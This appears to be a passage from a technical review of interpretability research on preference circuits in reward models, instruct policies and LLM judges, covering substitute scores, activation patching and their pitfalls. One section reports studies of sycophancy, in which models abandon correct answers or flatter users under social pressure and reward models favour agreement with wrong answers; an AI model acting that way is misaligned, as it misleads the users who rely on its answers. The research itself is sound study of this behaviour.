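Both margins measure how predictable an answer is, and predictable answers aren't always good. When Christian and colleagues looked at which tokens had the highest probability under fine-tuned policies as answers to their one-word question, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A", although they note that a different prompt might have helped. Averaging over tokens also means that an error lowers the score less in a longer answer. If one false word lowers an answer's log-probability by 4, the per-token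 score falls by 0.4 in a 10-token answer but only 0.1 in a 40-token one.

The choice of score can change how important a component appears. Suppose an intervention on one attention head lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −60 to −63.

| Score | Original margin | Drop | Drop as a share of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | −40 | 3 | −0.075 |
| Per-token log-probability | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
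| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The same head accounts for 60% of the preference, or 15%, or appears to work slightly against it.

In the table, the implicit reward's drop is exactly β times the raw drop. This always holds, because intervening on the policy doesn't change the reference model's log-probabilities. If a researcher averages the drops over the same set of pairs, both scores rank the components identically. Gradient estimates also agree, apart from the factor β. The reference model affects only the size of the margin, and so perhaps which pairs the researcher selects. A head that was just as important before preference training ranks as high as one that became important because of it.

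To isolate what training changed, the researcher can run both models on the same answer and copy activations from the reference model into the policy, one component at a time. The tokens match exactly, so there is no alignment problem. Replacing everything would turn the policy into the reference model and bring the implicit reward to zero, which gives each component's share a clear meaning. Tanwar and Atanasova used the same kind of patch between their reward models. (How researchers have used log-probabilities to locate preferences inside policies is a matter for the next section.)

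Component attribution is harder with log-probabilities, because there is no fixed reward direction. For a token v that follows a vector h, the log-probability is

$$\log \pi(v) = u_v \cdot h - \log \sum_{v'} e^{u_{v'} \cdot h}$$

where $u_v$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The first term splits into contributions from components, apart from the usual problem with normalisation, but the second doesn't. It cancels only when the two candidates are single tokens at the same position, which is the situation in a judge's verdict.

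### A judge's verdict

For a judge model that chooses between answers A and B, the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B" at the verdict serves as the reward score. This difference equals $(u_A - u_B) \cdot h$, so $u_A - u_B$ replaces the reward model's $w_r$.

The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so the researcher needs to run the judge twice. Let $d_1$ be the logit of the chosen answer's letter minus that of the rejected answer's letter when the chosen answer is A, and $d_2$ the same difference when the chosen answer is B. Then

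$$\text{content} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position bias} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Suppose the judge gives +1.2 and −0.4 in the two orders. The content score is 0.4 and the position bias is 0.8. The judge picks A both times, so position decides its verdict, although it also mildly prefers the chosen answer. A circuit search that used only the +1.2 run would mostly find components that favour A.

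The averaging works only if position adds the same amount in both runs. "Position bias" here also combines a preference for the letter A with a preference for whichever answer comes first. The researcher can separate the two by swapping the letters while keeping the answers in the same order.

A prompted judge is the easiest substitute to set up because it needs no training, no reference model and no token-by-token sum. Its circuit explains how the model judges under a particular prompt, and rewording that prompt can change the criteria. The components that produce a verdict may also differ from those that shape the model's own answers. The model should be prompted to give its verdict before any explanation, so that it can't copy the verdict from the explanation.

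Another option is to show the judge one answer at a time, ask whether it is good, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. This removes the order effect, but the judge no longer compares the answers directly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* included models trained to score answers this way and found that its main conclusions about reward models also held for them. A judge can also rate each answer on a scale. The natural score is then the expected rating, which the section on judges covers.

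### A probe trained on the policy's activations

With labelled pairs, a researcher can build a small reward model on top of a frozen policy. The simplest version is a linear probe at some layer L:

$$s(x,y) = w \cdot h_L(x,y) + b$$

Here $h_L$ is the vector at the answer's last token. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The vector $w$ then serves as a reward direction, and component attribution works as it does in a reward model.

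*SparseRM* is a more elaborate probe that uses the features of an existing sparse autoencoder. It first counts how often each feature is active at the last token of chosen answers and of rejected answers. It keeps the 128 features that most favour each side. For a new answer with activation vector z, it computes the inner product of z with each of these 256 feature directions:

$$v = \left( z \cdot d_1, \ldots, z \cdot d_{256} \right)$$

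A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns v into a score s. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\; \gamma - (s_{chosen} - s_{rejected})\right)$$

which stops pushing once the chosen answer leads by γ. The probe needs only about 1,000 training pairs for each task. The table gives its accuracy in percent at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it, along with versions that had different inputs. The three test sets cover two kinds of safety and truthfulness.

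| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole activation vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The whole vector does about as well as the selected directions, and random directions score only 1.4 to 2.9 points below the selected ones. Information that predicts the labels must be spread widely through this layer, so the probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features have a special role. The selection may help in other ways. When the researchers used each probe to filter training pairs that a policy had written, the selected directions led to policies that were 0.3 to 1.2 points better than those from the whole vector. They attribute this to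 better performance on unfamiliar answers.

A probe has two limits as the target of a circuit search. Components after the probe's layer $L$ can't affect its score, so their measured effect is exactly zero, however much they affect the policy's output. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, a probe at layer 31 excludes roughly the last quarter of the network. *SparseRM* also has a hidden layer, so no single direction determines its score. A linear scoring layer with weights $a_j$ would avoid this, because the score would be $\left(\sum_j a_j d_j\right) \cdot z$, a projection onto one direction.

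Like the classifiers that Wang, Huo and colleagues trained on reward models, a probe may detect information that the policy doesn't use. The researcher can test this by adding multiples of w to the activations at layer L while the policy generates answers. If the answers don't change in the expected way, the policy probably doesn't use that information.

### Loading errors that go unnoticed

Software can also supply a substitute score without the researcher's knowledge. Nadaf's library has a generic loader for unfamiliar models, which looks for a reward layer named "score", "classifier", "v_head" or "reward_head". If it finds none, it uses the last linear layer in a sequence of layers.

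Either guess can be wrong. A sentiment classifier may also have a layer called "classifier". In reinforcement learning, "v_head" usually refers to a value head, which predicts how much reward the policy will receive. If the real reward output is a small two-layer network, its last linear layer acts on that network's hidden units instead of the residual stream. Nadaf states that his methods are incompatible with non-linear reward outputs because these have no single reward direction.

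It is even easier to use an untrained reward layer by mistake. The saved file for an ordinary instruct policy contains no weights for a reward layer. If a researcher loads it through Hugging Face's sequence-classification class, which Nadaf's library builds on, the software fills the layer with random numbers, prints a warning that the model needs training, and continues. Every answer then gets a reward and every pair a margin, and a circuit search will return components that seem to explain the margin, even though it comes from random weights.

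The library's main correctness check, that the contributions add up to the model's own reward, won't detect this. The contributions add up to the output even if the output layer is random or was trained for another purpose. The check can still catch a loader that picked a layer the model doesn't use for its reward.

Two quick tests are more useful. The first is to load the model twice with different random seeds. If the rewards change, the output layer is untrained. The second is to score some pairs in which one answer is obviously better. On one such set, Skywork was right 93.5% of the time and ArmoRM 94.2%. Random directions would average about 50%, though one that happened to track length could do better or worse.

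The other substitutes can also fail without an obvious sign. If the reference model is the original base model instead of the version from just before preference training, the implicit reward includes everything the policy learned from instruction tuning. A judge's tokeniser may have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it, and reading the wrong logit still produces a plausible number. Checking the score by hand on a few pairs is the best protection against both errors.

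### Testing a substitute against a real reward model

A substitute score can rank answers well and still depend on different components from a real reward model, so accuracy alone can't validate it. The direct test is to compute both scores where a real reward model exists and compare the components behind them. Lin and colleagues' design would suit this test because it trains a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same pairs, so a given head is in the same place in both networks. They compared the two scores' accuracy and the quality of policies trained with each, but not the components behind the scores.

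The procedure could be as follows:

1. Divide the preference pairs at random into two halves.
2. On each half, measure every component's patching effect on the reward margin in the reward model, and on the substitute's margin in the network that produces it.
3. Correlate the reward model's ranking on one half with its ranking on the other half, and do the same for the substitute.
4. Correlate the reward model's ranking on each half with the substitute's ranking on the opposite half, and average the two results.

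The correlations in step 3 are the split-half baseline. They show how far two rankings differ through chance alone, and no substitute can be expected to match the reward much better than the rankings match themselves. A rough correction is to divide the correlation between the two scores by the geometric mean of the two baselines:

$$\rho_{corrected} = \frac{\rho_{reward,\,substitute}}{\sqrt{\rho_{reward,\,reward} \; \rho_{substitute,\,substitute}}}$$

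If the scores correlate at 0.45 and the baselines are 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected value is 0.60, so the substitute probably depends on a partly different set of components. With baselines of 0.5 and 0.45, the corrected value is 0.95. The rankings may then agree well, but there are too few pairs to measure either one reliably. Step 4 compares opposite halves because an unusual pair that appeared in both rankings could make the scores look more alike than they are.

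Nadaf's correlations between component rankings leave this question open, because Nadaf compared two methods under the same reward instead of comparing two scores, and used no split-half baseline.

A high correlation still needs a control, because components that matter for almost any text will rank highly under any score. The researcher should repeat the comparison with a score unrelated to preference, such as a random output direction. If that score's ranking matches the reward's ranking as well as the substitute's does, the correlation is little evidence that the substitute captures preference.

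The most practical test is to remove the 20 components the substitute score ranks highest from the reward model and measure how much the margin shrinks. Suppose removing the reward model's own top 20 eliminates 70% of the margin on new pairs, and removing random components from the same layers eliminates 10%. The substitute is useful for finding reward components if removing its top 20 eliminates 60%, but not if it eliminates only 15%.

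Low agreement can occur because the scores depend on different components or because the two training runs changed the same components in different ways. Training several reward models with different random seeds would show how much agreement to expect when only the training run differs. A substitute that passes the test on one open reward model may not work for a private one, since open reward models differ so much from one another.

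### What a published result should state

Readers need to know which network the circuit is in and exactly which score the search used. They also need the number of pairs, how well the answers' lengths matched, and how often the substitute preferred the chosen answer. Each substitute then requires some details of its own:

| Substitute | Details to state |
|---|---|
| Another reward model | Exact version, base model, training data, and how the researcher checked the reward layer |
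| Implicit reward | Exact policy and reference model, β, and whether the intervention changed one model or both |
| Log-probability | Raw or per token, and whether the sum includes the end-of-sequence token |
| Judge's verdict | Full prompt, the tokens for the two letters, and the results in each order |
| Probe | Layer, training pairs, linear or not, and accuracy against random directions |

The claim should also name the score. Another researcher can check that "these 12 heads account for 60% of the implicit margin on 300 pairs." Claiming that "these 12 heads produce the model's preference" requires a comparison with a real reward model, or evidence that changing the heads changes the answers the policy writes.

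## Preference circuits in instruct policies

Most of the components that determine an instruct policy's word probabilities handle grammar, facts and layout. A search for its preference circuit therefore targets only the components that preference tuning changed and that make the policy favour chosen answers over rejected ones. Finding them requires comparing the tuned policy with the model it started from.

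### Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model

The usual procedure is a form of activation patching in which the text stays the same and the model changes:

1. Run both models on the prompt with the chosen answer, then with the rejected one, and store the residual stream after every layer.
2. Compute each model's log-probability margin m, the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's.
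3. Run the base model again on both answers, but replace the stream after layer ℓ with the tuned model's. The remaining base layers finish the computation.
4. Record the new margin, and repeat for every layer.

The share of the tuning effect that the patch transfers is

$$\text{share}(\ell) = \frac{m_{base}[\ell \leftarrow tuned] - m_{base}}{m_{tuned} - m_{base}}$$

If the base model's margin is −2, the tuned model's is 6 and the patched model's is 4, the share is 6/8 = 0.75.

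The stream after layer ℓ contains everything that the earlier layers wrote, so the patch transfers the work of all tuned layers up to ℓ, and the 0.75 can't be credited to layer ℓ alone. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly notes that copying activations between models locates where information takes effect, which need not be where training changed the weights. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the vocabulary output remain. If tuning barely changed those, the share there must be close to 1, which is a useful check on any published result.

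### Preference or fluency

The margin can also rise for reasons unrelated to preference. Suppose tuning adds 0.1 to the log-probability of every token of assistant-style text. If the chosen answer has 80 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the margin rises by 8 − 5 = 3, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Matching the lengths removes this effect, but a chosen answer written in the style that tuning taught would still have an advantage. Components that only predict fluent assistant text would then look like preference components.

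A third model can separate the effect of learning preferences from the effect of seeing the text. It starts from the same base and trains on both answers of every pair by ordinary next-token prediction, without learning which answer people chose. It should therefore pick up the same style and vocabulary. If copying a layer from the preference-tuned model raises the margin, but copying that layer from this control does not, the layer encodes something closer to preference.

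### Is alignment localised?

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B into its base version, testing on 80 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. This raised the base model's preference margin, mainly when the activations were copied into the middle layers, with the largest increase at layer 8. The effect grew steadily as Chaudhury increased the proportion of tuned activations. Replacing activations with random noise, or with the base model's own, had almost no effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment in this model is located in a narrow band of middle layers and in a few directions.

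The choice of models limits that conclusion. The figure captions call the tuned model a DPO model, but the text describes supervised tuning. Either way, the two versions differ by all the tuning that turned a text predictor into a chat assistant, and the study did not control for fluency.

The small effect in late layers is also puzzling. If the patch covered the whole stream at every token, patching the last layer should have transferred nearly the full difference between the models. Perhaps the patch covered less than that, or perhaps the two models' margins hardly differed. In the second case, there was little preference to locate, and the peak at layer 8 comes from mixing the two models and would not appear in either one alone.

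Copying activations in the opposite direction, from the base model to the tuned one, changed the margin very little. Chaudhury interprets this as a one-way flow of alignment information. But this direction tests whether the tuned activations are necessary, and if layer 8 were a true bottleneck, replacing its activations with the base model's should change the margin noticeably. The result suggests that the tuned model can do without these activations, even though they can shift the base model.

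Chaudhury supported the patching with two linear analyses. The first used LASSO, a regression method that sets the weights of less useful variables to exactly zero, to predict how much patching changed the margin. Its inputs were the sizes of the differences between the two models' final-token vectors at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero weight, −0.18. The negative sign means that pairs on which the models differed more at layer 8 gained less from patching, which Chaudhury does not discuss. The zero weights are also weak evidence that the other layers don't matter, because differences at neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together and LASSO tends to keep only one of a group of correlated variables.

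The second analysis found the directions along which the tuned activations vary most, and copied only the components along the top four at layer 9. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury takes this to mean that preference occupies very few dimensions. But these directions describe how the tuned activations vary overall, not how they differ from the base model's. The base model's later layers also need much more than four numbers per token to predict text, so this patch should damage the model badly.

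Chaudhury sums log-probabilities over tokens without dividing by length, so a patch that only damages the model could still produce a large margin. If a patch lowered the log-probability of every token by 2, a rejected answer with 80 more tokens than the chosen one would lose 160 more. The noise control is evidence against this explanation, since strong noise should do similar damage, but Chaudhury doesn't report how strong the noise was. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset. This evidence makes layer 8 a reasonable place to start looking in Llama-3.2-1B, but it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

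### What happens when two half-models meet

A patched model runs one network's early layers and another's late layers, a combination that no one trained. In one test in *Represented but misread* (2026), a supervised-tuned model scored −0.04 and its base model scored higher. The base model with tuned activations copied in at layer 12 scored −0.48, well below both. The study concludes that such hybrids produce effects that come from the combination itself.

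One remedy is to subtract the disruption caused by copying activations from one model into another. In a test on arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) copied activations between two training stages of a model, once from the same sum and once from a matched sum with the opposite carry. The difference between the two results is the effect of the carry. The equivalent test for preferences would copy activations from the tuned model, once from the same answer and once from the other answer in the pair, and compare the results. This still wouldn't separate preference from fluency.

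Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests all four combinations of early and late layers. Let Y(early, late) be the logit of the tuned model's preferred next token minus that of the base model's, at the first position where the two models disagree. With T for tuned and B for base, the quantity of interest is

$$C = \left[ Y(T,T) - Y(T,B) \right] - \left[ Y(B,T) - Y(B,B) \right]$$

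The first bracket is the effect of installing the tuned late layers after tuned early layers, and the second is the effect of installing them after base early layers. If C is zero, the tuned late layers have the same effect in both cases.

Across five pairs of base and instruct models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added an average of 2.44 logits when they followed tuned early layers, but only 0.76 when they followed base ones. The difference, C, averaged 1.68 logits, so about two-thirds of the late layers' effect depended on computation that tuning had changed earlier in the network. By contrast, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for mathematics, added 3.28 logits on mathematics prompts when they followed its own early layers and 3.43 when they followed the base model's.

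Zhou's controls are better than most. Copying a model's own activations back into it reproduced its output exactly. Versions of Llama trained further on code or biomedical text became better at predicting that text, but their values of C on the common prompts were near zero (−0.002 and 0.018). More training therefore does not automatically produce dependence between early and late layers. But C measures what tuning changed, including formatting and chat conventions, and nobody had marked either token as better.

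For preference research, these results count against identifying a single layer as responsible based on one kind of patch. Chaudhury measured Y(T,B) in one direction and Y(B,T) in the other, but did not combine them into a test of dependence. Zhou's set includes Tulu, whose developers released separate checkpoints after supervised tuning and after DPO. These would be a better pair to compare because the comparison would exclude most of what the model learned about being an assistant.

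### Does the location depend on the training method?

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied refusal in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised tuning, supervised tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and ORPO, which trains on preference pairs. They then patched activations between 256 matched harmful and harmless prompts within each tuned model.

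In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised tuning was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal (0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, supervised tuning and ORPO both gave similar effects across all the tested components (0.24 to 0.47), while training with reasoning gave uneven effects, dominated by MLPs. The pattern evidently depends on the base model as well as the training method, since supervised tuning gave quite different results in Llama and Gemma.

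Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three architectures, the directions from supervised tuning and ORPO, a form of preference training, were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than it looks, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts with paired answers from a safety dataset, whereas the other methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary harmless requests.

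In every model, the effect of patching whole layers peaked in late layers, which seems to conflict with Chaudhury's middle-layer result. The method probably causes part of the late peak, since few layers remain after a late patch to change the result. The two studies also measured different contrasts, one between harmful and harmless prompts and the other between base and tuned models.

Another way to study where a model learns preferences is to restrict training to certain layers. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, ran DPO with small trainable adapters confined to one block of layers. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, adapters in the middle layers reached a lower DPO loss on unseen pairs than adapters spread over all layers with the same number of trainable parameters. But when a language model judged answers written by Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, neither arrangement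 was clearly better. The middle layers may be a convenient place to learn a preference, but these results don't show that a model learns it there when training is unrestricted.

Zhou's second experiment suggests that the location can change even if the behaviour doesn't. Two versions of the same model learned to give identical answers in identical formats, but one received the format request in ordinary words and the other as a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Learning the code raised C by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and C rose in all six comparisons. Two policies that prefer the same answers could therefore use different circuits.

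### Heads that follow a user's taste

The term "preference heads" comes from work on the preferences of individual users. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that help a model imitate a particular user, given a profile of that user's past writing. Such preferences differ from a learned standard of quality, which should apply to any user. A model can use a taste described in its prompt without any preference training, much as a base model continues a text in the style in which it began.

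They studied instruct versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each head h, they measured how much masking it raised the loss L, the average negative log-probability per token of what user u really wrote:

$$\text{score}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[ L(\text{without } h, u) - L(\text{full model}, u) \right]$$

A head that helps write headlines for any user will score well here, so the score needs a baseline without the profile. If masking a head raises the loss by 0.30 with the profile and by 0.28 without it, only 0.02 of the increase is related to the user.

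The top heads for different users hardly overlapped, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that each user's taste relies on different heads. The low overlap counts against the idea that the score finds only general writing heads, because those should appear on every user's list, but noise would also produce different lists. The headline dataset has roughly 18,000 examples from 1,500 users, or about 12 per user, which is little data for ranking the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B. Ranking the heads separately on two halves of one user's texts would show whether the list is stable.

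The researchers then amplified the difference between the model's outputs with and without these heads. On headlines, annotators preferred this method in 40 of 100 cases and an existing method in 34. On scholarly titles, it scored lower than all three comparison methods on word overlap with the real titles, in all three models. Random heads did worse than the selected ones, so the selection has some value, but the study doesn't show how a policy represents good answers in general.

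### What policies represent of their feedback

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to find traces of feedback in a policy. They defined a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that training causes and that improves performance on the training objective. In one task, they used reinforcement learning to make three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, write positive film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. In two other tasks, they used DPO to make models more helpful and harmless in one and more toxic in the other.

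They took the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most, converted their activations to sparse autoencoder features, and trained linear probes on those features. Probes for the DPO tasks distinguished positive from negative examples with at least 99.8% accuracy. Probes for the word ratings usually got the sign right, but their rank correlation with the true ratings was only 0.02 to 0.09. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although the word's true rating was 2.7.

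A language model can tell toxic text from polite text before anyone trains it on feedback, so the near-perfect accuracy may not come from preference tuning. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared probes on the model before and after tuning and found that tuning only modestly improved the separation of chosen and rejected answers. The choice of dataset mattered more. Shuffling the labels made the separation disappear, but it would also remove a separation based on length or style.

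Marks and colleagues zeroed features that GPT-4 had described as relevant to the film-review task, to test whether those features had a causal role. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. These effects are small for features that supposedly carry the feedback. Marks and colleagues state that they do not explain how the features work together, so their results are best seen as evidence about what one can read from a policy, not as a description of a circuit.

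### Sycophancy as a test of localisation

Sycophancy is a useful test of whether feedback training installs compact circuits, because reward models can reinforce it. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured agreement with a user's wrong answer, even on questions they got right when the user expressed no opinion. If feedback training does install compact circuits, one for sycophancy should be among the easier ones to find.

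In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Probes could identify these reversals almost anywhere in Gemma-3-4B, with accuracy of up to 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs. The researchers then added or subtracted the probes' directions while the models wrote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that turned wrong.

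| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLPs, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Only the attention heads gave a clear improvement over random directions. In the MLPs, an accurate probe was no better than a random direction for changing the behaviour. The result is strong for Llama but not for Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, so Gemma's improvement would be only about four reversals.

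The most predictive heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while the least predictive heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. The most predictive heads plausibly carry the user's doubt forward to the second answer. However, a probe whose input includes activations from after the apology could detect the apology instead of whatever caused the reversal.

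Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found much less localisation. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations with social pressure and used system prompts to induce three kinds of agreement: warm accommodation, flattery and conflict avoidance. From layer 14 onward, linear probes distinguished the three perfectly, while a classifier given only the written answers reached 57.8%. The system prompts may account for some of this, since a probe can detect an instruction in the prompt. But probes also reached 96.7% when the situation alone induced the behaviour.

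The researchers then disabled 96 attention heads in six layers, one at a time. For 26 heads, the disruption was greater for warm accommodation than for flattery or conflict avoidance. They found no head specific to either of the other two. The 26 heads don't form a compact circuit, because disabling the most important of them together caused less than 5% of the disruption caused by disabling the whole layer.

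Flattery shows that a signal can be readable from a model's activations without coming from a local mechanism. Adding eight directions to the activations of a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards flattery, but removing the same directions from a flattering run changed almost nothing. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, with the same information also present elsewhere in the residual stream. The first test alone would have been misleading evidence for a compact flattery circuit.

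Neither study shows whether feedback training created these heads, because both examined only tuned models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) repeated its analysis on Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, using the same wording for both. The late heads that retrieve the answer had nearly identical effects in the two models, averaging 0.118 and 0.117 for the ten strongest. Heads that carry the user's stated opinion were already active in the base model, and tuning made them stronger. A search limited to components that appear only after tuning would have missed this mechanism.

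## Circuits in models prompted to act as judges

An instruct policy has no reward output, but it can be prompted to rate an answer. If the prompt ends "how helpful and aligned is this response? Rating:", the next token is the rating. To trace that rating through the network, a researcher first has to convert it into a number that responds to small changes in the network.

### From a printed digit to an expected rating

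The printed digit is a poor choice because it stays the same until another digit becomes more probable. The usual replacement is the expected rating, which is the sum of each rating times its probability:

$$EV = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

P(r) comes from a softmax over the logits of the five digits at the last token of the prompt. In this invented example, the judge prints a 4 for both answers:

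| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Printed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 3.3 |

The 1.0 difference between the expected ratings replaces the reward margin. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores based on a judge's probabilities distinguish answers better than its printed ratings do.

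The expected rating has no fixed reward direction, because its slope with respect to the logit of digit r is P(r)(r − EV), which changes with the probabilities. A component that always raises the logit of "4" would therefore lower A's expected rating (0.5 × −0.3 = −0.15) and raise B's (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35). The softmax covers only the digit tokens, so the formula gives a plausible number even if the model was about to write a sentence instead of a digit.

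### Tracing the connections behind a rating

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five instruct models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model did five tasks, rating sentences for grammar (CoLA), pairs of sentences for logical consistency (MNLI) or similarity (STS-B), Yelp reviews for how positive they were, and RewardBench answers for helpfulness. Only RewardBench is a preference task, and in it the judge sees one answer at a time, as a reward model does.

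The search had four steps:

1. Pair two texts that deserve different ratings and have the same number of tokens. For RewardBench, these were the chosen and rejected answers.
2. Run the judge on both texts and use one backward pass to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference in expected rating.
3. Combine the estimates over 100 to 500 pairs and keep the connections with the largest scores.
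4. Start from the run on one text, restore those connections to their values from the other text, and measure how much of the difference in expected rating returns.

The method, position-aware edge attribution patching, extends gradient-based patching to connections between tokens. A judge needs these to compare, say, a premise with a hypothesis earlier in the prompt. For a head that carries information from token i to token j, the score is

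$$m \, A_{ji} \left( v_i^{clean} - v_i^{corrupted} \right) \cdot \nabla_{z_j} EV$$

Here $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ is the vector that the head extracts at token i, and $z_j$ is the head's combined output at token j. In half the pairs, the "clean" text deserves the lower rating. The sign m (+1 or −1) prevents the two halves' contributions from cancelling.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. The search is very selective, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task. On RewardBench, Gemma-3-27B needed only five connections. But those five may not be the ones that compute the rating. The restored values come from a run in which the whole network was working, so a few connections near the output can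 carry a judgement that thousands of earlier ones produced.

Two of the four exceptions are in Llama-3.1-8B, where recovery rose more slowly on MNLI and peaked at about 0.40 on Yelp. The other two are Gemma-3-12B on Yelp and on RewardBench, where recovery stayed near zero even with 200 connections. The method therefore found no compact circuit in Gemma-3-12B for RewardBench, the only preference task.

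The pairs that Feldhus and colleagues call minimal are often quite different sentences or answers of the same length, so they have the same confounds as natural pairs. The preference circuits were also less stable than most. When the researchers traced the circuit on two halves of the RewardBench pairs, the Jaccard overlap between the top 100 connections was about 43% in both Qwen models and 26% to 29% in the Gemma models. The overlap was 59% to 77% for sentence similarity, and chance was below 7%.

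The choice of search method matters even more. On a sample of ten MNLI pairs, the overlap between the top 200 connections and those from ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, was only 2% to 3%. This is still above chance, and the overlap between components was higher (16% and 31%). The results are therefore better evidence of which components take part in judging than of how they connect.

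### A shared evaluator with separate outputs

The purpose of the study was to explain why a judge's verdict depends on the format of the question. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (A middling rating and a "No" are not clearly inconsistent, though larger discrepancies also occur.)

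Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit for each task, using a question that called for a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the overlap of the rating and classification circuits the latent evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit the task formatters. They hypothesize that the latent evaluator evaluates the text and the task formatters turn the result into a digit or a word. If so, a judge model's verdicts could be inconsistent even when its internal evaluation is not.

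For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 attention heads analysed belonged to both circuits. The heads' positions fit the hypothesis poorly. If the evaluator comes first and the formatters come last, the shared heads should generally be in earlier layers than the rating-specific heads, but the three shared heads are in the last three layers and eight of the nine rating-specific heads are in layers 6 to 26. The shared MLPs in the middle layers fit better.

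The study also found that the shared evaluator at 50 connections lies entirely inside the one at 100, and so on up to 1,000. This is necessarily true because each circuit's top 50 connections are among its top 100, so any connection the circuits share at 50 they also share at 100.

### What else the evaluator does

Components shared by two judging prompts might just be needed for reading text. To test this, the researchers zeroed the shared evaluator's heads and MLPs and asked the model factual questions. As a control, they zeroed the same number of heads and MLPs chosen at random from the rest of the network. The table gives accuracy in percent on two of the five tests. Guessing would score 25% on clinical knowledge and 50% on true-or-false claims.

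| Model | Parts zeroed | Clinical: before | evaluator | random | Claims: before | evaluator | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 78 | 48 | 20 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76 | 47 | 22 | 78.5 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 79 | 18 | 56 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 88 | 85 | 63 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

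In every model except Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the evaluator did less damage than zeroing random parts on all five tests, apart from Llama's result on claims. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator in these models is a specialised module for judging.

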